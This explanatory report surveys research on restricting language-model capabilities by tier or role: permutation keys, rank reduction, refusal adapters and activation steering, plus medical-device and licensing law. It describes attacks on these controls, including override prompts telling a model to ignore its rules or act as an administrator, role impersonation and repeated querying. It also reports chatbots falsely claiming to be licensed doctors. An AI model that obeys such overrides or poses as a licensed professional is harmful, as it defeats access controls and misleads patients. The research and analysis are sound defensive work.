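The public model still uses those parameters, though. In the toy example, fine-tuning might change neuron A's multiplier from 2 to 3 to improve the keyed model, and the public model's output would then change as well. The second stage therefore minimises

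loss = keyed model's error on private text + β × KL(original public model, current public model)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Suppose the original public model gave two possible next words a probability of 50% each. If fine-tuning shifts them to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02. If it shifts them to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51, so large changes are penalized far more than small ones. The researchers set β to 0.1. A higher value keeps the public model closer to the original but limits how much the keyed model can learn.

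### Spanish, instructions and invented biographies

El Feghali and colleagues pretrained two main models on English web text, one with 180 million parameters and one with 650 million. They then tested three kinds of private capability.

The first was Spanish. As the 650-million-parameter model trained on 4 billion tokens of Spanish text, the keyed model steadily improved at predicting Spanish, while the public model did not. Both stayed about as good at English. Given the start of a sentence about the capital of Spain, the keyed model continued in Spanish, calling the city one of those in the province of Madrid. The public model repeated the prompt with fragments of the word "español".

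The second was following instructions, measured with AlpacaEval, in which another AI model judges answers to everyday requests. Within 500 training steps, the keyed model's win rate rose from about 50% to over 85%, while the public model's fell to about 15%. The two rates add up to about 100%, which suggests that the judge was comparing the two models with each other. If so, the keyed model's score shows only that it usually beats a model with no instruction training, which is a low standard.

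The third test used facts about 400 invented people, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary. The researchers gave the 180-million-parameter model three facts about a person and asked for the fourth. The keyed model learned to answer every question correctly, and the public model never got one right.

These are clean results, but in each case the private material was largely or wholly absent from the pretraining data. The public model had little ability in Spanish because it was pretrained on English text, and it could not have learned the salary of an invented person. Ordinary web text, however, is full of medical knowledge, so both models would learn it during joint pretraining, before the developer had locked anything. To reserve diagnosis for hospitals, a developer would probably have to filter medical text out of the public data first, which raises the same difficulties as in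 GRAM.

### The cost of a second model

Running both arrangements at every training step roughly doubles the computation. In experiments with the smaller model, El Feghali and colleagues found that running the keyed arrangement only once every 20 steps added about 5% to the computation, with little loss of quality. The public model also needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same prediction error. If both figures hold for a larger model, training a public model to match an ordinary one would take about 11% more computation (1.05 × 1.06 ≈ 1.11).

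Applying the key to a model with 30 billion parameters took about 41 milliseconds, so a hospital with the key could use the keyed model for some requests and the public one for others.

The key is also small, because it lists positions and contains no weights. El Feghali and colleagues compared it with a LoRA adapter, which a developer would otherwise have to send to each qualified deployer. An adapter with 1% of the model's parameter count learned Spanish about as well as the keyed model did.

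| Model size | Adapter | Key | Adapter ÷ key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 3 MiB | 5.85 KiB | 560 |
| 650 million | 11 MiB | 12.71 KiB | 859 |
| 100 billion | 1.9 GiB | 265.58 KiB | 7,378 |

The key sizes are theoretical minimums. With N places to choose from, the number of possible sets of k swaps is

N! / ((N − 2k)! × 2ᵏ × k!)

For example, four neurons and one swap give 24 / (2 × 2 × 1) = 6 possible keys. The minimum size is the number of bits needed to pick out the right key from all the possible ones. The actual key files are plain text and take up more space.

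The smaller size may not benefit deployers much. A hospital that can download a 100-billion-parameter model can also download another 1.9 GiB. El Feghali and colleagues also argue that withholding adapters goes against open science because outside researchers can't study them. But researchers without the key can't run the keyed model either, so publishing its weights in scrambled order gives them little more to study.

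### Three nested tiers

The researchers also trained a 180-million-parameter model with three keys, each of which moves a different 5% of the parameters. The first key adds German, the second Turkish and the third Spanish. Access is cumulative, so a deployer at the second tier applies the first two keys and gets German and Turkish. As training added each language, a further penalty preserved the earlier ones. The public model's prediction error changed by less than 0.005 throughout. For comparison, the prediction errors of the main 180-million and 650-million-parameter models differ by about 0.34.

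Nested tiers suit levels of clearance better than tasks. If diagnosis is the first tier and coding the second, a software firm that qualifies for coding also gets diagnosis. If the order is reversed, a hospital that qualifies for diagnosis also gets coding. With five tasks, nested tiers allow six capability profiles, including the public one, while switching each task on or off separately allows 32.

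Since the keys move different parameters, a deployer could apply the second without the first, but the model was never trained that way. Guo and colleagues got four independent keys to work in an image classifier, so unlocking tasks independently may be possible in a language model too. Supporting every combination of tasks would be harder, because the weights would have to work in many more arrangements. The number of keys is also limited, since twenty keys of 5% each would leave no fixed parameters for the public model to rely on.

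### How well the key protects the private model

El Feghali and colleagues tried to recover the biographies without the full key. In one test, they trained the public model on half of the biographies and asked it about the other half. It answered no questions correctly, even after 100 passes through the data, so it did no better than a model that had never seen any biographies.

The comparison with password-locked models, which quickly recovered their hidden skills, is not entirely fair. Learning one invented person's salary doesn't help a model infer another's, but coding and diagnosis are general skills, so practice on some problems helps with others. The biography test is good evidence that the method hides isolated facts, but much weaker evidence that it hides skills.

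When the researchers applied a random subset of the key's swaps, the model recalled almost nothing until the subset included more than 90% of them. This suggests that someone who learned most of the key still could not use the private model.

The private training leaves traces because the neurons that the key moves tend to end up with smaller weights. Given the number of moved neurons, a simple test based on weight size identified just over half of them. Knowing which neurons move doesn't reveal which ones to swap with each other, but El Feghali and colleagues warn that a stronger attack could use this information to narrow the search.

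They also stress that they have no cryptographic proof of security. There are far too many possible keys to try them all, but a scheme with that many keys can still be easy to break. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, yet people solve such ciphers as newspaper puzzles. Guo and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network has a rearrangement that performs a given hidden task is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. This result concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't show that the key to any particular language model is hard to find.

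The other main limitation is model size. The larger of the two main models has 650 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the smallest language model Wang and colleagues encrypted with SecNeuron. El Feghali and colleagues describe their three tests as stand-ins for sensitive capabilities, which such small models don't have. They warn that in larger models the two arrangements may interfere with each other differently, or private capabilities may leak in new ways.

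### What an attribute policy would have to add

A tier key contains no attributes. It is a list of swaps that is the same for every deployer at that tier and works for anyone who has it. To give diagnosis only to licensed hospitals, the developer needs a separate policy for who receives the key. It could check each application itself, or encrypt the key under (Institution = Hospital) AND (Licence = True), as SecNeuron does with its AES keys. Encrypting the key this way should be easy to add because the key is small, but El Feghali and colleagues haven't tried it. They say only that real deployments would need careful key management.

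The policy would control only who can obtain the key from the developer. As with SecNeuron's keys, a hospital could keep using the list of swaps after its licence expires or pass it on. A leaked key would unlock the extra capabilities in every public copy of the model, including copies downloaded before the leak. Because all the hospitals have the same key, the developer couldn't tell from a leaked key which hospital it came from.

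Replacing the key would require pretraining the model again, because the weights were trained to work with one particular set of swaps. Even then, the old key would still unlock copies of the old weights.

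## How can one organisation give its staff different capabilities from one model?

A hospital has more control over how its staff use a model than the developer has over how the hospital uses it, because every request from a physician, nurse or billing clerk passes through the hospital's software. That software can change how the model runs for one person and undo the change for the next, without encryption or a secret key.

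Published methods limit the internal computation available to a request, attach small sets of weights that make the model refuse, or shift the model's activations while it writes an answer. A hospital could use any of them on top of the capabilities the developer has allowed it to unlock.

### Signals, allocator and enforcer

Rauba and colleagues presented least-privilege language models at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Their design has three parts.

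- Signals are what the software knows about a request, such as its text, the user's role or signs of risk.
- The allocator is a rule that turns those signals into a privilege setting.
- The enforcer applies the setting inside the model while it computes the answer.

In a hospital, the main signal would be the role attached to a user's login. The allocator could then be an ordinary attribute policy that gives physicians a higher setting than clerks, provided someone has checked who is a physician. Rauba and colleagues list the user's role as a possible signal, but their experiments use only the prompt text.

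One of the allocators the researchers tested starts every request at the lowest privilege and raises it as long as the model is unsure of its answer. They asked Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, whether a string of letters contained a shorter one. With this allocator, the model kept 90% of its accuracy while using 20% of the full privilege on average.

Granting privilege according to the model's uncertainty is efficient, but it doesn't control access. If a clerk asked a difficult medical question, the model's uncertainty would rise and the allocator would grant more privilege. A hospital would need to cap the privilege for each role. The design allows such caps, but the experiments don't include them.

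### What a lower rank prevents

The privilege setting is a rank. A weight matrix (a table of weights) turns one list of numbers into another, and its rank is the number of independent directions in which the output can vary. Rauba and colleagues rewrite each matrix W as a sum of simple pieces, each of which is a column b multiplied by a row a:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

The full model uses all the pieces, and a setting of g keeps only the first g. For example, this matrix has two pieces:

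[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

The semicolons separate the rows. At rank 2 the matrix is complete, and at rank 1 only [2 2; 2 2] is left.

| Input | Output at rank 2 | Output at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |

At rank 1, the two output numbers are always equal, so the matrix can't distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1). A prompt can't restore the matrix's missing component because it changes only the input.

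The guarantee covers one matrix, not a whole capability, because a transformer's layers add to a running value and the same information may reach the output by another route. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that a particular rank corresponds to a particular skill.

An ordinary model quickly breaks down when someone removes pieces of its matrices, because it was never trained to work without them. Rauba and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their models on about a billion tokens of general text. At each step, they adjusted the weights to reduce the model's error both at full rank and at one randomly chosen lower rank. Afterwards the models predicted text about equally well at all but the lowest ranks.

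Lowering the rank everywhere weakens the model on all difficult tasks. To block one subject, Rauba and colleagues lowered the rank of only a few feed-forward matrices. They tested each matrix separately and kept up to 20 whose reduction lowered accuracy by at least one percentage point on the blocked subject and at most one on other subjects. They then searched for the best combination. They report settings for Qwen2.5-0.5B that suppress chemistry, or chemistry and biology together, without harming other subjects. Later tests of the same technique on questions not used in the search found much smaller effects.

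### LOCKET: one refusal adapter for each feature

A hospital could also leave the model's computation alone and train the model to refuse. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025), presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, proposes this for companies that want to sell chatbot features separately. It mentions medical diagnosis as a feature that a provider might keep locked except for approved users.

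LOCKET uses adapters, the small sets of add-on weights described earlier, but each one removes a feature. To train an adapter that locks mathematics, the provider collects questions on the subject and pairs each with two answers. The preferred answer is a fixed message that the user isn't authorised, and the rejected one is the correct solution. A separate penalty keeps the model's ordinary conversation close to the original.

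The software also uses latent adversarial training to prepare the adapter for attacks. For each question, it finds a small change to the model's activations that makes a real answer more likely, then trains the adapter to refuse despite that change. Manipulative prompts also work by changing activations, so this should make the refusal harder to get around.

When a clerk logs in, the software attaches the adapters for all the features that the clerk may not use. Simply adding these adapters together makes the refusals too strong, and the researchers' models began answering every prompt with "Sorry, sorry". LOCKET therefore limits the strength of the combined adapter in each layer:

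limit = τ × strength of the strongest single adapter in that layer

Strength here means the most the adapter's matrix can stretch any input, and τ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the strongest adapter has a strength of 1.0, the sum of the adapters has a strength of 1.7, and τ is 0.85. The software multiplies the sum by 0.85 / 1.7 = 0.5.

He and colleagues tested four features on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They scored mathematics and general knowledge by the share of correct answers, and the other two by how many words the output shared with a reference answer.

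| Feature | Nothing locked | Mathematics locked | General knowledge locked | Database queries and general knowledge locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Database queries | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Summaries | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| General knowledge | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every locked feature scored zero in all combinations of the four. He et al. report that unlocked features lost at most 7 percentage points (which they write as 7%). Mathematics fell from 0.28 to 0.21, losing a quarter of the model's original score. They attribute this to mathematics questions in the general-knowledge data, which taught the general-knowledge adapter to refuse some mathematics. A hospital would probably see the same effect between features such as diagnosis and drug-dose calculation.

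Four automated methods for finding prompts that defeat a lock succeeded in at most 5% of attempts against LOCKET, compared with up to 97% against a password-locked model. An attempt counted as successful if the response contained no refusal words such as "sorry", so the figures don't show how often the attacker got a correct answer.

LOCKET needs only one adapter per feature. Attaching the adapters takes about a second at login and doesn't slow the answers down. However, He and colleagues chose τ separately for each combination of adapters, using 100 examples from each test set. An organisation with many job profiles would have to repeat that tuning for each one.

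More features also cause more interference. When the researchers locked seven features of DeepSeek-7B-Math, the score on philosophy, the only feature left unlocked, fell from 0.49 to 0.34. The model still answered about a tenth of the questions correctly in three of the locked subjects. This was a hard case because five of the eight features came from the same general-knowledge test, but the functions that a hospital wants to separate may be just as similar.

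If the hospital's software fails to attach an adapter, the clerk gets the full model, and any feature without an adapter is open to everyone. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. Attaching every adapter at the start and detaching the permitted ones after login would protect against a failed login, but features without an adapter would still be open to everyone.

### The same question, answered differently by role

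Sometimes all staff are allowed to ask a question, but not all of them should get the same facts. A physician asking about a patient may need the full record, while a logistics manager may need only the discharge date. Two related methods from researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China apply permissions to knowledge instead of tasks. Both rely on the observation that a model's activations differ measurably when the same question is accompanied by different permissions.

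*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called AAAC that involves no training.

1. For each permission class, the software runs sample questions through the model and averages the activations in a few middle layers. The average is that class's anchor.
2. When a user asks a question, the software measures how far the activations are from the anchor for the user's class.
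3. If the distance is small, the model answers normally. If it is very large, the software returns a refusal.
4. In between, the software moves the activations towards the user's anchor and slightly away from the anchors of classes that the user doesn't have.

The shift in the last step is

0.6 × (user's anchor − activation) − 0.02 × (sum of (other anchor − activation))

If a model has a single activation of 5, the user's anchor is at 2 and one other anchor is at 9, the shift is 0.6 × (−3) − 0.02 × 4 = −1.88. This moves the activation to 3.12.

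Zhang and colleagues tested AAAC on 11,000 synthetic questions about a company with five departments. Under AAAC, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters used restricted terms at a rate of 0.5% to 0.9%. The rate was 1.8% to 3.3% when the system prompt listed the rules and 2.5% to 4.7% with no rules. The ordinary questions were not a demanding test, because the models seldom used restricted terms even without rules.

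When users pretended to have another role, they got past AAAC 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 28% to 31% when the rules were written in the prompt and about 90% when there were no rules. AAAC made responses 10% to 25% slower. On Gemma-7B, it satisfied permitted requests less often than the written rules did (a score of 0.75 versus 0.81). Zhang and colleagues tested only single questions, and note that a user might piece together restricted information over several turns.

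Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, train a small correction for each permission level instead of using averages. They found that permissions mostly affect a few directions among the model's activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 directions out of 3,584 accounted for 80% of the variation. PERMIT therefore reduces the activations in one layer to 32 numbers, z, and computes new ones:

z′ = Wz + b

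Each permission level has its own matrix W and list b. The software converts the change from z to z′ back into the form of the model's full set of activations and adds half of it to them. A second version multiplies each of the 32 numbers by a value between 0 and 1, but it generally worked less well. The rest of the model stays frozen, and the corrections amount to about 0.002% of its parameters.

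The experiments used about 16,000 hospital documents covering medical practitioners, accountants, logistics administrators and human resources managers. Sun and colleagues gave each role four permission levels. In one example, users ask for a patient's personal details. Those at the lowest level learn only that the patient's visit concerned a health matter. The second level gives the patient's age, sex and symptoms, the third adds the name, and the highest adds the address and telephone number.

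The table compares PERMIT with written rules and with ControlNet, an earlier method that also steers activations. Leakage is the share of answers that contained at least one forbidden fact. The F1 score, from 0 to 1, measures how completely and accurately the answers gave the permitted facts.

| Method | LLaMA3.1-8B leakage | LLaMA3.1-8B F1 | Qwen2.5-7B leakage | Qwen2.5-7B F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
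| No rules | 96.8% | 0.85 | 97.0% | 0.77 |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.83 | 42.2% | 0.54 |
| ControlNet | 1.0% | 0.62 | 17.7% | 0.62 |
| PERMIT | 0.0% | 0.83 | 2.5% | 0.80 |

When prompts told LLaMA3.1-8B to ignore its rules or act as an administrator, leakage rose to 1% with PERMIT, a small addition to the model, compared with 14% for rules in the prompt. The measure is based on exact matches with forbidden text, so it might miss a paraphrased diagnosis. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend using PERMIT alongside existing access controls.

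In these experiments, the software included the forbidden facts in the record it put in the prompt. If a clerk must never see a patient's telephone number, the hospital can delete it from the record before the model reads it, and then no prompt can extract it. PERMIT is more useful when the model needs a fact to answer well but shouldn't disclose it, or when the sensitive material is in free text that software can't easily redact.

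### Two restrictions on one person, two people sharing answers

Staff often have more than one restriction, and staff talk to each other. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) studies what happens to permissions in both situations. It uses the same technique of lowering ranks as the least-privilege models, which Vanagas also worked on. Each of the 84 feed-forward matrices in Qwen3-1.7B can have one of ten ranks, which gives 10⁸⁴ possible settings, and each capability profile corresponds to one of them.

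The settings form a lattice, meaning that any two have a meet (the highest setting that is no higher than either) and a join (the lowest setting that is no lower than either). The meet has the lower of the two ranks for each matrix, and the join has the higher.

Suppose a model has three matrices, each with a rank that can be set from 0 to 10. A hospital's nurse profile bars coding by lowering the rank of matrix 2, and its clerk profile bars diagnosis by lowering the ranks of matrices 1 and 3.

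| Profile | Matrix 1 | Matrix 2 | Matrix 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Clerk | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Meet: one person with both restrictions | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Join: a nurse and a clerk who pool answers | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the hospital bars a trainee from both tasks, the trainee gets the meet of the two profiles the hospital has already tested, which is a setting lower than either. The hospital has to check that the trainee can still do permitted work at this setting.

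The join represents the combined access of a nurse and a clerk who ask questions for each other. They can get both code and diagnoses, since each task is open to one of them. The harder case is a task that both are barred from. If the nurse's profile suppresses cybersecurity through matrix 2 and the clerk's suppresses it through matrix 1, their join is the full model, which suppresses nothing. Vanagas and colleagues therefore require that a group's join also block any task that every member is barred from.

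This requirement is cautious. Deployers who pool decryption keys can run the join itself, but the nurse and the clerk have only the answers of two weakened models, so they may not be able to do everything the join can. The requirement would also be hard to meet. In the Qwen3 experiments, three of the four joins were identical to the full model, because the profiles had lowered different matrices.

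### Why permitted tasks can suffer from harmless restrictions

Vanagas and colleagues prove that a restriction still holds when another is added, if lowering a rank never makes the model better at the barred task. Accuracy rose in 383 of 2,016 measurements with a single lowered matrix, by up to 4.3 percentage points, so this condition isn't always true. But the proof requires it only where profiles combine. On questions the researchers had kept out of the search, no combination weakened a restriction by more than 2.4 points.

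No similar guarantee exists for permitted tasks. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly if it scores the right option above the others, however small the lead. Suppose the right option leads by 5 points and each of two profiles reduces the lead by 3. Either profile alone leaves a lead of 2, so the answer is still correct, but both together bring it to −1, which makes the answer wrong. If every question in a permitted task were like this, two profiles that cause no collateral loss separately would together make the model get every answer wrong.

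The researchers found that combining profiles had a small effect in Qwen3. The model answered 92 of the permitted science questions correctly under each of the biology and chemistry profiles alone, but got 3 of those 92 wrong with the two combined. The effect was larger in SmolLM2-1.7B, a model from a different family. No single profile changed its accuracy on subjects such as philosophy and history by more than 1.6 percentage points, but all three together reduced it by 17.1.

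A hospital therefore can't approve two profiles separately and assume that the combination is safe. Combinations also made the models less fluent. Vanagas and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and every combination of separately chosen profiles exceeded that limit. Searching for all the restrictions at once did find settings within the limit, but running a new search for every combination removes much of the convenience of combining restrictions.

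### Results that disappeared on new questions

For the barred subjects, the researchers used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They split every test in half before measuring anything, used one half to search for profiles, and looked at the held-out half only once. The table shows how many percentage points Qwen3's accuracy fell on each half. The last column is calculated from the reported figures. Guessing would score 25%.

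| Profile | Barred subject | Fall on search half | Fall on held-out half | Held-out accuracy that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Biology | 7.5 | 3.8 | 61.3% |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 16.0 | 5.3 | 42.5% |
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 3.4 | −1.0 | 42.6% |
| All three | Biology | 8.6 | 6.1 | 59.0% |
| All three | Chemistry | 6.1 | 9.0 | 38.8% |
| All three | Cybersecurity | 2.3 | 0.3 | 41.3% |

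When the other two restrictions were added, the chemistry restriction seemed to weaken on the search half, from 16.0 points to 6.1, but it strengthened on the held-out half, from 5.3 points to 9.0.

The reversal comes from how the search selects profiles. A profile can score well because it suppresses chemistry in general, or because it happens to disrupt the particular questions in that half. The search selects for both, so the winning profile's score depends a good deal on luck. The researchers didn't select the combined profile for its score, so its score depended less on luck and looked weaker by comparison. The chemistry profile lost this advantage on new questions.

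Throughout the study, other results from the search half also shrank or reversed on the held-out half. In 180 comparisons between a combined profile and one of its parts, the combination appeared to weaken the restriction 102 times on the search half but only 35 times on the held-out half. Scores on permitted science subjects had seemed to rise by 2.9 points under the biology profile, but they fell by 1.7 points on new questions.

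Chemistry has only about 200 questions in each half, so the difference between 5.3 and 9.0 points is seven or eight questions. The better evidence that restrictions still hold when combined is that only one effect remained significant after the researchers corrected for the large number of comparisons, and in that case the restriction became stronger.

The restrictions that survived were already weak. With the biology profile, Qwen3 still answered 61% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, compared with 65% for the full model. The cybersecurity profile had no effect on new questions, even though it exceeded the fluency limit. This may be partly because the full model was less accurate on cybersecurity, so the profile had fewer correct answers to remove. In SmolLM2, the chemistry profile increased accuracy on barred chemistry questions by 4.1 points, and only the biology restriction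 was clearly distinguishable from no effect.

This makes it doubtful that lower ranks could stop a clerk from using the model for diagnosis today, at least in models of this size. The experiments are still useful to anyone who tests access controls. Many methods choose neurons, layers or strengths by trying out alternatives, so part of the reported effect may be luck unless the final test uses new questions.

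### Refusing, suppressing and removing

A model that refuses may still compute the answer. Rauba and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to judge whether the brackets in a string were balanced, then told it to refuse and write a poem about the moon. Its accuracy fell nearly to chance, but a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) could still read the correct judgement from the last layer almost as often as the model normally gave it. When the researchers lowered the rank to 64 or less, the probe failed as well.

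That experiment shows that a low enough rank suppresses the computation itself. It doesn't show that lowering the rank can suppress one task alone, because the researchers lowered it throughout the model, and accuracy also collapsed when the prompt asked for a normal answer. Vanagas and colleagues used probes on profiles aimed at one subject. On held-out questions, these profiles behaved much more like a real loss of knowledge than like an output filter, but most of the knowledge remained.

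Removing a capability deletes it from the weights on the server. This is the safest option for a capability that nobody in the hospital needs. Physicians need the model's diagnostic capability, so removal suits it only if the model has modules that the software can load for one user and leave out for another.

| | Refusing | Suppressing | Removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | LOCKET | Lower ranks | Deleting a module |
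| Capability in the stored weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Capability during a barred request | Intact behind the refusal | Reduced | Absent |
| Restoring it for a permitted user | Detach the adapter | Raise the ranks | Load the module again |

AAAC and PERMIT are harder to classify. They change the activations during a request, but neither study tests whether a probe could still read the restricted facts afterwards.

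In principle, suppression is better than refusal because a user who gets past a refusal has the capability at full strength. Users can also get past refusals and filters by asking repeatedly, but repetition can't restore a computation that the software has switched off. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a barred answer on each independent attempt, a user who asks a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

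In the published results, though, refusal works far better. LOCKET reduced scores on locked features to zero and let through at most 5% of attacks, while lower ranks had an effect of a few percentage points on held-out data. A hospital choosing now would do better with refusal adapters, a limit on repeated attempts, and a log that someone reads. It could add suppression later if the method improves.

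### What depends on keeping the weights out of reach

All of these methods assume that users can't alter the model. LOCKET, by He and colleagues, is designed for users who see only the model's responses. Vanagas and colleagues limit their claims to the same kind of user, because lower ranks don't withstand retraining. Zhang and colleagues also assume that no one steals a login or tampers with the server.

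Someone who holds the weights, such as the hospital itself, could leave out the adapters, set the ranks back to full or skip the step that shifts the activations. El Feghali and colleagues raise this objection to using rank control to restrict released models.

The hospital's system administrators are in the same position. Anyone who can copy the model file from the server, or edit the software that assigns the settings, can use all of the model's capabilities, whatever their role allows. The hospital has to protect both with ordinary access controls and give few people access.

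## Can clinical diagnosis be defined and gated as a task?

The rule (Institution = Hospital) AND (Licence = True) treats diagnosis as a single function with a clear boundary. Suppose a 60-year-old man has a fever and a cough. Someone might ask a model what pneumonia is, which illnesses could explain his symptoms, what his chest X-ray shows, or which antibiotic he should take. Answering any of these questions requires much the same knowledge of how pneumonia presents, what resembles it and how doctors treat it.

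A definition therefore has to depend on the request, not the subject matter. In a differential diagnosis, the request describes a particular patient and the answer lists conditions that could explain the findings, usually with the most likely first. General health information isn't about a particular patient, and a treatment recommendation proposes what to do for a particular patient.

These definitions are good enough for sorting test questions but not for controlling access, because a user can easily rephrase a request for a diagnosis as a general medical question. "Which illnesses cause a fever, a stiff neck and a rash?" mentions no patient, yet a parent who asks it gets the same list as one who describes a sick child. Locking parameters can't separate the two requests, since both need the same knowledge. A developer might be able to withhold medical knowledge as a whole, but probably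 not diagnosis alone. A run-time gate can at least filter requests by their wording, though users can change the wording.

Reading scans may be an exception, because models that accept images often have a separate component that converts the image into numbers. A developer could withhold that component without affecting the model's ability to answer written questions about pneumonia.

### What SecNeuron's Health task measures

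Wang and colleagues take their Health data from BioASQ, a question-answering challenge based on biomedical literature, and score it by next-token accuracy.

If each word is one token, the sentence "The most likely cause of his symptoms is pneumonia" has nine tokens. A model that correctly predicts every token except "pneumonia" scores 89%, although it has named the wrong disease or none, while a model that correctly predicts only "pneumonia" scores 11%. The fall in Health accuracy from about 47% to 26% when SecNeuron blocked the task therefore doesn't measure how many correct diagnoses the model lost.

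### How device regulators divide up the same work

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains the four conditions a function must meet to fall outside the definition of a device.

1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or a pattern of repeated measurements.
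2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional and doesn't replace that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The table applies these conditions to functions offered to a clinician.

| Function | FDA's treatment |
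|---|---|
| Reference information about a disease | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis |
| Ranked treatment options for a diagnosed condition | Not a device, on the same condition |
| Several possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | Not a device, on the same condition |
| One diagnosis from the same data, when the alternatives are highly improbable | FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules |
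| Possible diagnoses from the appearance of an abnormality in an image | Device |
| An alarm for stroke or sepsis | Device |

A small change in what software does can change how it is regulated. Software can escape enforcement if it drafts a summary of a radiologist's written findings, but not if it makes the findings from the image. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, while readings every 30 minutes from a continuous monitor count as a pattern. Estimating a patient's future risk of a heart problem is treated more leniently than predicting one in the next 24 hours, when the clinician may have no time to check the reasoning.

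Whether software counts as a medical device depends on who uses it as well as what it does. Software that offers the same list of possible diagnoses to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device, although under separate policies the FDA does not enforce device requirements for some lower-risk software.

Language models may not meet the fourth condition. The FDA recommends a plain description of how the developer built and validated the software, what data it relied on and how the patient's details led to the recommendation. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The developer trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but the software counts as a device because the clinician can't tell which information it used or which variables mattered. A general open-weight model without clinical documentation would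 probably fail the condition for similar reasons. Checking the user's licence wouldn't help, because even a licensed physician can't review the basis for a recommendation if nobody has disclosed it.

European Union rules start from the manufacturer's stated purpose. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025), also non-binding, treats software as a medical device if the manufacturer intends it for diagnosis, prediction, treatment or certain other medical purposes. Software that only retrieves records by simple search doesn't qualify, but a natural-language search that contributes to a medical purpose may. Possible harm to patients doesn't affect whether software counts as a device.

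The law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *Software under the medical devices regulations* that the EU's classification Rule 11(a) covers software whose information people use to make diagnostic or therapeutic decisions. A program that lists possible diagnoses for a physician could therefore be regulated as a medical device in the EU but not in the United States.

Because of this focus on purpose, gating clinical diagnosis might bring a developer under regulation that an ordinary release would have avoided, though a court or regulator would have to settle that. A developer that releases a general model without medical claims has stated no medical purpose. If it locks one function, labels it "clinical diagnosis" and offers it to licensed hospitals, it comes much closer to stating one. Under the EU guidance, labels, instructions and sales materials count as evidence of purpose, and each module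 of modular medical software must meet the rules independently.

### Laws against practising, or pretending to practise

Professional licensing law governs who does clinical work, not which product they use. US states have begun applying it to AI.

In May 2026, Pennsylvania used an existing law to sue the company behind Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, for practising medicine without a licence. An investigator had told a character named Emilie, described as a doctor of psychiatry, that he felt sad and empty. According to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals* (2026), the state alleges that the chatbot offered him an assessment, told him it could prescribe medication and gave an invalid licence number. White (2026) reported in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue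 to pose as doctors* that chatbots on five other websites also gave false licence numbers when a journalist asked.

California's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) makes the state's restrictions on professional titles enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses those titles. It also forbids wording that implies the system's advice comes from a licensed human, and it counts each prohibited phrase as a separate violation.

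A lock on medical capability would do little about either case. Claiming to be a psychiatrist takes no medical knowledge, so a model that had lost its Health neurons could still make that claim, and it would give worse advice.

A second California law, AB 1979, concerns the clinical work itself. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, as GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) records. According to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026), the bill the legislature passed leaves the final say to a doctor or nurse and bars health providers from using AI for work the law reserves for licensed professionals. Hospital groups, health plans and technology companies objected that its definition of AI was too broad and could cover tools already in wide use.

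The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) sets out an earlier draft, from July, that drew fine distinctions. The draft barred clinics and hospitals from using AI to guide an unlicensed person through a clinical function that requires a licence, except when that person was a trainee on a supervised course. The enacted text may differ, but a policy author would face the same cases.

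Other states draw the boundary elsewhere. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Utah has moved in the opposite direction, waiving its licensing laws for a pilot of a chatbot called Doctronic. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Doctronic has renewed prescriptions without a doctor since January. It asks about the patient's medication and history, checks a national pharmacy database, then renews the prescription or refers the patient to a doctor. In April, the state's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the pilot on safety grounds, and the state refused.

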